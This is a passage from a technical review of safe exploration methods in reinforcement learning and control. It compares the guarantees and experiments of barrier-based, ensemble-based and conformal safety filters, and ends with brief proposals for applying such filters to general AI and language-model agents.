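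For the squared exponential kernel with n_x state variables, any method needs at least of the order of

(σ_noise²/ε²)(log(B/ε))^(n_x/2)

measurements to come within about ε of the best performance. SageDynX needs at most of the order of (1/ε²)(log(1/ε))^(2n_x). Both grow mainly as 1/ε², so Prajapat and colleagues describe the method as close to optimal for this kernel. The logarithms still matter in practice. With four state variables, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the logarithmic factor is about 21 in the lower bound and about 200,000 in the upper one.

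For the Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions, the lower bound is on the order of (σ_noise²/ε²)(B/ε)^(n_x/ν), and the gap between the bounds is wider. For a function of d inputs, γ_N grows like N^(d/(2ν+d)), up to logarithmic factors, according to the sharper 2021 rates that Prajapat and colleagues cite. With ν = 5/2 and two inputs, making ε ten times smaller multiplies the lower bound by about 630 and the upper bound by about 46,000. With four inputs, the factors are about 4,000 and 10¹⁸, and with five or more, the proof gives no upper bound. The gap may mean that the method is inefficient for rough functions or that the proof is loose.

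The lower bounds come from a bandit problem with no unsafe inputs, so they don't measure how much harder safety makes exploration. They also cover only a single step, so they don't settle whether the exponential growth with plan length is necessary. Prajapat and colleagues mention an earlier analysis in which the growth is only polynomial, but it makes different assumptions and has no safety constraints.

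### The drone and the racing car

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on two larger simulated systems. A drone with six state variables had to trace a heart shape in a steady wind, and a car with four had to follow an oval track. They compared SageDynX with a controller that learned nothing and with one that explored first, then switched to the task after 500 steps for the drone and 1,000 for the car. They measured regret, the accumulated distance from where a controller with perfect knowledge would have been.

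SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of either alternative on both tasks, averaged over ten random seeds, and broke no constraints. Computing a sequence of actions for the car took about 32 milliseconds, within its 60-millisecond time step. These results are good evidence that exploring only what the task needs saves time.

The experiments support the safety theorem less well. The planner checked 15 sampled models rather than every model within the bound. The theory then requires tighter constraints to account for the unchecked models, but the experiments left this tightening out, and Prajapat and colleagues adjusted the number of samples until the plans satisfied the constraints. Ten runs without a violation are also compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

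The starting data also matter. The drone's model began with 256 measurements, covering every combination of two values for each state variable and action across the whole permitted range. A real drone would have to collect these before safe exploration began. The models were also easy to learn, with 21 features for the drone and nine for the car, so the tests did not involve the difficulties of a general kernel.

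### Other places to start

Brogat-Motte and colleagues study systems whose motion is random, such as a vehicle in turbulence. In their method, a control is a whole sequence of actions described by a few numbers, such as two successive headings. The algorithm starts with one control known to be safe and one known to end where the system can be reset. It runs each chosen control many times to estimate the probabilities of safety and of a successful reset, then uses a kernel to find similar controls that are also likely to be safe and allow a reset.

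The safety condition requires the system to be inside the safe region with probability at least 1 − ε at each moment. Different runs may leave at different moments, so the chance that a run leaves at some point can be much greater than ε. The theorem can also require a vast amount of data. For sufficiently smooth dynamics, an accuracy of η takes up to about 1/η³ controls, and running each one about 1/η⁹ times is enough. With η = 0.1 and all constants equal to 1, that is a thousand controls and a billion runs of each.

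In one simulation, a vehicle in a square area had to return to the centre after each run. The experiment tested 1,000 controls at each of several limits on the probability of failure, then measured how well the model predicted the safety of controls drawn from the whole range.

| Permitted probability of failure | Mean squared error in predicted safety |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 |
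| No limit | 0.002 |

An error of 0.70 is very large for a probability, and it probably arises because the model predicts values near zero wherever it has no data, so it treats most untested controls as unsafe. That is the right default for safety, but it means the strictest explorer learned little about most of the range. Brogat-Motte and colleagues report that exploration slows down near controls whose safety is close to the limit and may stop there. Their theorem guarantees that predictions are accurate within the final set of trusted controls, but not that this set is large.

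Wendl and colleagues start from a complete policy that is cautious but performs poorly, perhaps because it comes from a simulator or old data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, tries to improve on this policy while keeping total harm within a limit. Before each action, it adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm from taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. Suppose the limit is 25, the harm so far is 10, and later harm is not discounted. The agent may take an action with an estimated further harm of 12, but not one with an estimate of 16.

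The algorithm plans new policies in its learned model, where an episode ends whenever the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives only the reward that the cautious policy is guaranteed to earn, so it has an incentive to find better behaviour that doesn't trigger the takeover. A bonus for visiting uncertain states expands the range of safe policies while the agent works on its task.

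Wendl and colleagues prove that the average performance over all episodes approaches the optimum, but their bound on total regret over N episodes grows as √N times the information gain to the power 7/2. This bound is therefore useful only if the information gain grows more slowly than about N^(1/7). For the error bound to tighten, the information gain only needs to grow more slowly than √N.

In a test on a real remote-controlled racing car that had to get past three tyres, the method roughly doubled the reward of the starting policy in five repetitions and stayed within the cost limit throughout. This is more realistic evidence than a simulation, but the practical version used neural networks, to which the proved error bound does not apply. The limit also applies to expected cost, so if each crash costs 1 and the limit is 0.1, a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten can still count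 as safe.

| Method | What the designer must supply | Resets needed | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | A Lyapunov function and a policy that is safe in a small region | Yes, in effect | Staying in the certified region |
| Prajapat and colleagues | A safe set in which the system can be held and steered under every model | No | Every constraint at every step |
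| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | One safe control and one that permits a reset | Yes | The probability of being safe at each moment |
| Wendl and colleagues | A cautious policy that meets the cost limit | Yes | Expected cost over an episode |

The cautious policy is probably the easiest of these to obtain, since many machines already have a controller that works. But Wendl and colleagues assume that this policy has no higher expected future cost than the best policy at any state, including states it would never visit by itself. A policy that drives well from the starting line may be unable to recover from a skid caused by an exploratory action.

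### Safe policies that exploration cannot reach

The guarantee of Prajapat and colleagues covers only policies that can change gradually into a certified one while remaining safe throughout. Suppose a drone has certified a route to the left of a pillar. A route to the right may be just as safe, but any gradual change from one to the other would include routes that hit the pillar. The guarantee covers the right-hand routes only if the drone can certify one of them in some other way. This might be possible if the air behaves similarly on both sides and the drone's model can use data from the left to predict behavior on the right.

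For the cart with a fast stretch in its track, measurements from the near side do not show how the cart would move on the stretch. This cart would cross successfully, but a cart with the same measurements on a different track might hit the wall. No rule based on those measurements can allow the first cart to cross without also allowing the second. More measurements on the near side would not help.

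### Why the first action needs prior knowledge

Berkenkamp and colleagues state that safe learning is impossible without assumptions, and Brogat-Motte and colleagues say that it cannot begin without a known safe control. Neither paper proves this, but a simple case does. Suppose the cart with the unknown wiring is right at the wall, with a drift of 0.5. Only commands of −0.5 or below are safe if the motor is wired one way, and only commands of 0.5 or above are safe if it is wired the other way, so no command is safe in both cases.

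Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. The probabilities of picking a command from the first group and from the second add up to at most 1, so one of them is at most a half. Any method's first action therefore fails at least half the time under some wiring. With k possible wirings that each require a different action, no method can guarantee more than a one in k chance that its first action succeeds. A better learning algorithm would not change this, because the controller has no data yet.

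The necessary knowledge, or safe seed, can be a distance and a speed limit instead of a policy. As calculated earlier, the same cart has time to learn its wiring if it starts half a metre from the wall and samples fast enough. The distance and the speed limit together let Capone and colleagues do without a backup controller, but the designer still has to know the speed limit before the cart first moves.

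## Neural network models, where the bound is estimated and not proved

The proved bounds suit machines with a few state variables. A simulated two-legged walker, a standard test in reinforcement learning, has 17 state variables and six actions, so a model of it has 23 inputs. For a squared exponential kernel, the growth rate of γ_N given earlier is then (log N)²⁴. After a million measurements, this is about 2 × 10²⁷ if every hidden constant is 1. The bound is guaranteed to tighten only if γ_N grows more slowly than √N, which is 1,000 at that point. An exact Gaussian process would also have to store 10¹² kernel similarities, or about eight terabytes. With camera images, the kernel has to measure how similar two pictures are. Comparing them pixel by pixel works badly, because a slight turn of the camera changes most of the pixels even when the scene is almost the same.

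Neural networks can handle this much data and this many inputs, but they have no usable proved bound on their error. In *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), Luo and Ma called it a challenging open question how to obtain a calibrated dynamics model in theory, especially when new data differ from old. Like most researchers in the field, they instead used an *ensemble*, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Each network predicts the next state and usually also the noise around it. Where the predictions differ, the data presumably don't determine the next state, so the difference serves as an estimate of the model's error.

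### What disagreement measures

An optimistic assumption is that the true value and the predictions of K networks behave like K + 1 independent draws from one distribution. The true value is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it lies outside the range of the predictions with probability 2/(K + 1). For five networks, that probability is one third. Reducing it to 5 per cent would take 39 networks, and that figure would apply to only one prediction at one state.

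Real ensembles do not meet even this assumption, because their members share the same data, architecture and training method, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the cart has driven only on the first half of its track, where the drift is 0.5. Five networks fit those data and all extend the flat line to the wall, where they predict drifts between 0.47 and 0.53, but the true drift is 0.9. A filter that allows for the highest prediction requires u ≤ h − 0.53, and the cart hits the wall at a velocity of 0.37, although full reverse would have held it back. Testing the networks on held-out data from the first half of the track would not reveal the problem. A Gaussian process with a short length scale would have had nearly its prior uncertainty at the wall.

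Replacing the proved bound with an ensemble changes some steps of the safety argument and leaves others alone.

| Step | With a Gaussian process | With neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| The model's error stays within its bound | Theorem, given the kernel and norm | Assumption, testable only where there are data |
| The barrier is valid | Assumption about the true system | The same, or a search that finds no counterexample |
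| Some action passes the filter | Follows from the margin and a narrow bound | Observed in trials, or replaced by a fallback |
| Meeting the barrier condition keeps the system safe | Theorem | The same theorem |
| More data tighten the bound | Theorem for some kernels | Observed in experiments |

### Learning the barrier too

Luo and Ma used neural networks for the dynamics, the barrier and the policy. Their algorithm, CRABS, starts with a policy that is safe but earns almost no reward. It then repeatedly collects data, retrains the dynamics model, learns a barrier for the current policy and improves the policy within that barrier.

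The barrier has the form

h(x) = 1 − log(1 + exp(f(x) − f(x₀))) − B(x),

where f is a neural network, x₀ is the starting state and B is a handmade function that is close to zero at typical safe states and above 1 at every unsafe one. Whatever the network's weights, h is about 0.31 at the start and negative at every unsafe state. Training only has to ensure that the policy never leads from a state with h ≥ 0 to one with h < 0. To do this, the algorithm searches for the state inside the set whose predicted next state has the lowest h, and adjusts the barrier to remove the violation. It keeps many candidate states at once so that they don't all settle on the same weak point. When the search finds nothing, that is evidence for the barrier but not a proof, since a violation may lie where the search did not look.

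During exploration, the agent samples several noisy actions and takes one that keeps every predicted next state inside the set. If none does, it follows the certified policy. (The published pseudocode accepts actions that bring h down to −1 instead of 0. This looks like a leftover from another convention, because the rest of the paper uses 0.)

The proof assumes a calibrated model. In practice, the confidence region contains only the mean prediction of each network in the ensemble, and the true next state will almost never match one of these points. The method therefore works only if h at the true next state is at least as high as its lowest value among the predicted states, or if the policy has enough slack to make up the difference.

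The tests used four simulated tasks with a pendulum or a cart and pole, and in three of them the reward drew the agent towards the edge of the safe set. CRABS had no violations in four runs on each task. The baselines were an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm (SAC) and three safe-learning methods (CPO, RecoveryRL and SQRL). All four had many violations, often hundreds, even though RecoveryRL and SQRL had received 40,000 steps of earlier data containing both safe and unsafe behaviour. These methods learn what is unsafe by experiencing it, so they could hardly have avoided violations altogether. The comparison with a version of CRABS that used a handmade safe region instead of the learned barrier is more informative. That version had many violations and earned little reward, which suggests that much of CRABS's success came from learning the barrier.

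Luo and Ma kept to systems with two to four state variables, because accurate models of larger systems need far more data.

### What zero failures can show

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of N trials without a failure is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/N), the largest failure rate still plausible after N failure-free trials. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so this rate is about 3/N when N is reasonably large.

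| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53 per cent |
| 16 | 17 per cent |
| 59 | 5 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 per cent |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million |

Four runs without a failure on one task are thus compatible with a method that fails in half of its runs. Pooling all 16 runs of CRABS lowers the upper limit on the failure rate to 17 per cent, but that treats four different tasks as one. Counting episodes instead of runs would lower the limit further, but the rule does not apply to episodes. The episodes of one training run share a model and a policy that keep changing, so they are not independent trials with a fixed failure rate.

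The result also applies only to the test conditions. A thousand simulator runs without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate in that simulator, but not on a robot with different friction. A proved bound covers every system that satisfies its assumptions, including untested ones.

### Treating uncertainty as failure

If an ensemble's predictions are trustworthy only near its data, a filter can keep the system there. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a filter to avoid both states the designer has declared failures and states and actions where the ensemble's predictions are too spread out. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, needs a definition of failure and some initial data, but no hand-designed barrier or equations of motion.

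The filter is itself a policy, trained entirely inside the learned model. At each state it outputs a vector c of length at most 1, which defines the permitted actions u by

w·u ≥ b, with w = c/|c| and b = (2|c| − 1)(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

For a single action between −1 and 1, c = 0.75 permits only actions of at least 0.5, and c = −0.5 permits only actions of at most 0. A very short vector permits almost every action. The robust filter can run out of permitted actions, but this filter always permits at least one, so it will output an action even in a state where no action is safe.

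In training, the filter receives a reward of 1 for every step in the region where the system is safe and the model is certain. Leaving that region ends the episode with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), where γ (here a discount factor, not the information gain) sets the filter's planning horizon. With γ = 0.99 the penalty is 100, and a total expected value of zero corresponds to a failure after about 69 steps. A small extra penalty on the length of c discourages the filter from blocking more than necessary. The agent then learns its task in the real environment under the filter, the new data enlarge the region where the model is certain, and the cycle repeats.

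Eisele and colleagues ran Dyna-SAuR with ten random seeds on a cart and pole that had to reach a goal, and on the 17-variable walker. They compared it with PPO-Lagrangian, which limits failures on average, with DH-RL, which learns a similar filter through direct interaction, and with a model-based learner that ignores safety. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than any of these methods, and at most one on the cart and pole. It also earned the most reward of the safe methods on the cart and pole, and matched PPO-Lagrangian's reward on the walker. The learner that ignored safety earned more reward on both tasks.

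This is strong evidence that avoiding uncertain regions reduces failures, because the final cart-and-pole policy operated far from the initial data, so the agent had not stayed safe merely by standing still. The evidence for the walker is weaker, because its certain region grew less and its performance stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues take this as a sign that the method does not yet expand efficiently in many dimensions. The designer derives the uncertainty threshold from the training data by a rule of thumb, and no theorem links it to the true error, so a region where the networks agree on a wrong answer still counts as certain. Even if only one of ten runs failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 39 per cent.

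### Noise in place of disagreement

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the barrier filter of the earlier methods. It trains an ensemble of models of the form f(x) + g(x)u on a million recorded transitions before the agent starts to learn its task. The filter applies the discrete-time barrier condition with an allowance for uncertainty. When no action satisfies the condition, a slack term lets the filter violate it with a penalty.

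The allowance is the average of the noise levels that the individual networks predict. It leaves out how much their drift predictions differ, so it does not measure what a safety proof would need. Suppose five networks predict drifts of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each with a noise level of 0.02. The filter would use a drift of 0.5 and an allowance of about 0.04 at two standard deviations, although the drift predictions have a standard deviation of 0.28.

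The published formula also subtracts the allowance from the predicted state before evaluating h. This is cautious only if h increases with every state variable. For the cart, h = 1 − x decreases with position. If the predicted position is 0.95 and the allowance is 0.1, the formula evaluates h at 0.85 and gives a distance of 0.15 to the wall, but the cart could be 0.05 beyond it. A speed limit has the same form. The code may treat the sign differently, but under such constraints the formula as printed makes actions look safer as the model becomes more uncertain.

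In the experiments, three simulated robots (a hopper, a walker and a running "half-cheetah") had to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. Narava and colleagues report that, over five seeds, their method had substantially fewer violations than three methods that limit expected cost, with comparable reward. They counted violations in ten evaluation episodes after each policy update, so the results measure the safety of the policies that training produced, not of the training itself. The count also leaves out a million earlier transitions, the same number the agent took while learning the task.

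### A probability with violations attached

Other work does compute a bound on the probability of failure. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combine a neural network policy with a barrier built from kernels, for systems whose motion is random. Their barrier B has the opposite sign convention to h: it is at most η at the start, at least ν at every unsafe state, and never negative. If its expected value rises by at most c per step, then

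probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps ≤ (η + cT)/ν.

The reasoning is similar to the gambler's-wealth argument behind the Gaussian process bound. Both rely on the fact that a non-negative quantity with a small expected value seldom becomes large. With η = 0.1, ν = 1 and c = 0.001, the limit is 30 per cent over 200 steps. Over 1,000 steps it is 110 per cent, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent.

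The algorithm, KBSE, estimates the expected rise from data and changes the agent's action when the barrier indicates danger. The results show how much observed safety can differ from guaranteed safety.

| Simulated task | State variables | Violations during training | Average cost in tests | Guaranteed probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | 342 | 18.2 | 0.572 |
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 24 | 0 | 0.972 |
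| Walker | 17 | 7,289 | 0 | 0.915 |
| Ant | 27 | 105,113 | 0 | 0.729 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 923 | 0 | 0.872 |

The ant's final policy broke no constraint in the tests, but its guarantee allows a failure in 27 per cent of episodes, and there were more than 100,000 violations during training. Majumdar and colleagues do not report training violations for the four baselines, so the experiment does not show that KBSE explores more safely. In the tests, KBSE earned the highest reward on four of the seven tasks and tied for it on another, usually without breaking a constraint.

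The guarantees are doubtful. The theorem requires independent samples. The algorithm draws its samples at random from stored data, but that does not make them independent, because a changing policy collected the data in long sequences. The printed formula for c also takes a minimum over states and a maximum over actions. The theorem requires the reverse, because the inequality must hold at every state for at least one action. With the formula as printed, a barrier could pass even if it fails in most states.

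The allowance for estimation error is a further problem. The stated error is 3.45/√N at 95 per cent confidence with the kernel's constant equal to 1. It enters c at every step, multiplied by the barrier's norm, which is at least ν. No expected fall in B can offset this allowance at the state where B is lowest, so over 1,000 steps it adds about 3,450/√N to the failure probability. Bringing this below 0.1 would take about 1.2 billion samples, so the reported probabilities probably rest on a smaller error term.

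### Safety in a learned latent space

A robot whose only sensors are cameras has no list of positions and speeds on which to define h. Researchers train two networks that together form a *world model*. The first, an encoder, compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers called a *latent state*, and the second predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. A classifier trained on labelled examples marks which latent states are failures, and a safety filter can then work on latent states as it would on ordinary states.

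The model's errors are harder to notice here. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose training images never showed it entering one of two forbidden regions. When the model predicts what happens as the car drives into that region, the car in the predicted images jumps to a safe place. This predicted state resembles the training data, so checking it alone would not catch the mistake. The check has to consider the state and action that led to the prediction.

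Their method, UNISafe, uses an ensemble for this purpose. It pools the members' predictions, measures the entropy (spread) of the pool and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. The result is zero when all members predict the same distribution, however noisy, so it measures only the disagreement between members, which CAPSULE's allowance leaves out. UNISafe counts transitions where this disagreement exceeds a threshold as failures. It then uses a reachability computation inside the world model to find the states from which the robot can avoid both these and the known failures, along with a fallback policy for doing so.

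In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling it. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe, total spread of the predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |
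| UNISafe, disagreement only | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Accounting for uncertainty cut failures by a third compared with the filter based only on labelled failures. The arm still failed in one trial in five, which is far from reliable for a safety filter. Using the total spread, including noise, prevented slightly more failures but left the arm unable to finish in over a quarter of trials. The team also tested UNISafe, trained on 720 recorded attempts, on a real arm playing Jenga. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, it fell less often with UNISafe than with the filter based only on labelled failures.

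### What conformal calibration promises

UNISafe sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which needs neither a kernel nor a limit on the norm. If 99 past prediction errors and one future error are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the future error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It is therefore at most the 95th smallest past error with at least 95 per cent probability. This holds even for a poor network, because its larger errors widen the bound.

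The guarantee depends on which scores are used for calibration. Seo and colleagues use scores from familiar transitions, since by definition they have no examples of unfamiliar ones. Their guarantee therefore limits how often the filter flags familiar behaviour as unfamiliar, but not how many dangers it misses. An infinite threshold would satisfy the guarantee and detect nothing. They acknowledge that it covers only this component, not the safety of the whole system. The calibrated threshold still mattered in practice. On a simulated car, the filter recognised 95 per cent of unsafe states with that threshold, but only 43 per cent when they raised it by 0.3.

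Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, aim to guarantee the safety of the robot's whole planned motion. They calibrate the size of the latent model's prediction error and build an ellipsoid around each prediction that should contain the true next latent state. A planner carries these ellipsoids forward and accepts a plan only if every possible state within them satisfies the constraints. To keep the total failure probability over T steps to at most δ, a union bound allows each step a failure probability of δ/T. With δ = 0.05, this requires at least 399 calibration scores for 20 steps and at least 19,999 for 1,000 steps. If there are fewer scores, the method sets the error bound to infinity.

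Nath and colleagues calibrate the constraint classifier on images that violate the constraint. This limits how often a violation passes as safe, which is the error a safety guarantee has to limit. A simulator renders and labels these images, so no robot has to fail to produce them. Nath and colleagues report that their method is safer and succeeds more often than earlier world-model planners, in simulation and on real hardware.

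The guarantee assumes that errors during operation are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues state this assumption and support it by calibrating on varied, randomised runs. Correlation within runs weakens it. Successive errors in one run tend to be alike, so 5,000 transitions from 100 runs may give little more information than 100 independent scores. Seo and colleagues allow for this by giving each run a single score. Planning also weakens the assumption, because a planner chooses among many plans by their predicted outcomes and so favours those where the model's errors are optimistic. A filter that picks from twenty candidate actions has the same bias.

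Exploration is especially likely to break the assumption that new data follow the same distribution as the calibration data. If the cart calibrates its error on the first half of the track, where its drift estimate is accurate to within 0.05, the conformal bound will be about 0.05. Near the wall the true error is 0.4 on every step, so a bound meant to hold 95 per cent of the time never holds there. Giving more weight to the calibration data that most resemble the new states can correct for a moderate shift, but this fails if none of the data resemble them.

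Nath and colleagues confine every plan to an ellipsoid around the calibration states, which protects the guarantee but limits exploration. The constraint applies only to latent states, not to actions. In the car experiment of Seo and colleagues, a check that also used only latent states led to a filter that recognised only 56 per cent of unsafe states.

### Barriers around the data

Keeping a system near its data is itself a control problem, because a familiar state can lead unavoidably to unfamiliar ones, just as a car can be too close to an obstacle to stop in time. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) defines a function that gives, for each state and action, the lowest data density the system would later encounter if it acted to keep that minimum as high as possible. Keeping this value above a limit keeps the system in well-sampled regions at all later times, not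 just at the next step.

Such a barrier guards against model error, but a state can be dangerous even where the model is accurate. If the training data include crashes, the barrier may not prevent them. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by learning only from safe demonstrations, so that staying near the data also means staying safe. However, the filter then cannot distinguish harmless unfamiliar states from hazardous ones. In the block-pulling task, the filter trained only on successes failed more often than UNISafe, which was also trained on failures.

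### Proposals for general AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the same pattern from robots to powerful AI systems. A safety case would have three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification under the model. These correspond to the learned dynamics with their error bound, the safe set and the invariance proof. The argument for this approach is that tests cover only some situations, and a capable system may meet, or seek out, ones that nobody tested.

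In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya, Bland and colleagues train a filter for agents built on language models. It predicts where a course of action leads and replaces a risky action with one meant to return the agent to safety. Most guardrails for such agents instead block outputs they classify as harmful, but refusing to act is not always safe, as when a cart is drifting towards a wall. In simulated driving and online commerce, the filter steered agents away from collisions and bankruptcy while largely preserving task performance.

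The designer can write down h in both test settings, because a car has a distance to the next obstacle and a business has a bank balance. Most uses of a language model have no such quantity. For an assistant that drafts contracts or edits software for strangers, there is no agreed list of state variables, and the text of the conversation leaves out most of what the consequences depend on, such as who will run the software. There is also no agreed function whose sign separates acceptable outcomes from harmful ones. Without a state and a way to measure distances between states, a bound on the model's error is undefined, and the filter has no error margin to subtract.

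A learned latent state could fill the gap, as it does for camera images, if somebody can label failures and the latent state retains whatever matters for safety. A toppled tower is easy to label, but nobody can check whether a latent state captures a harm that nobody has defined. The claim is easier to defend if it is restricted to tasks with a measurable limit, such as how much money an agent may spend or which files it may change. For those tasks, the designer can state a barrier and often enforce it with ordinary access controls, without learning the dynamics.
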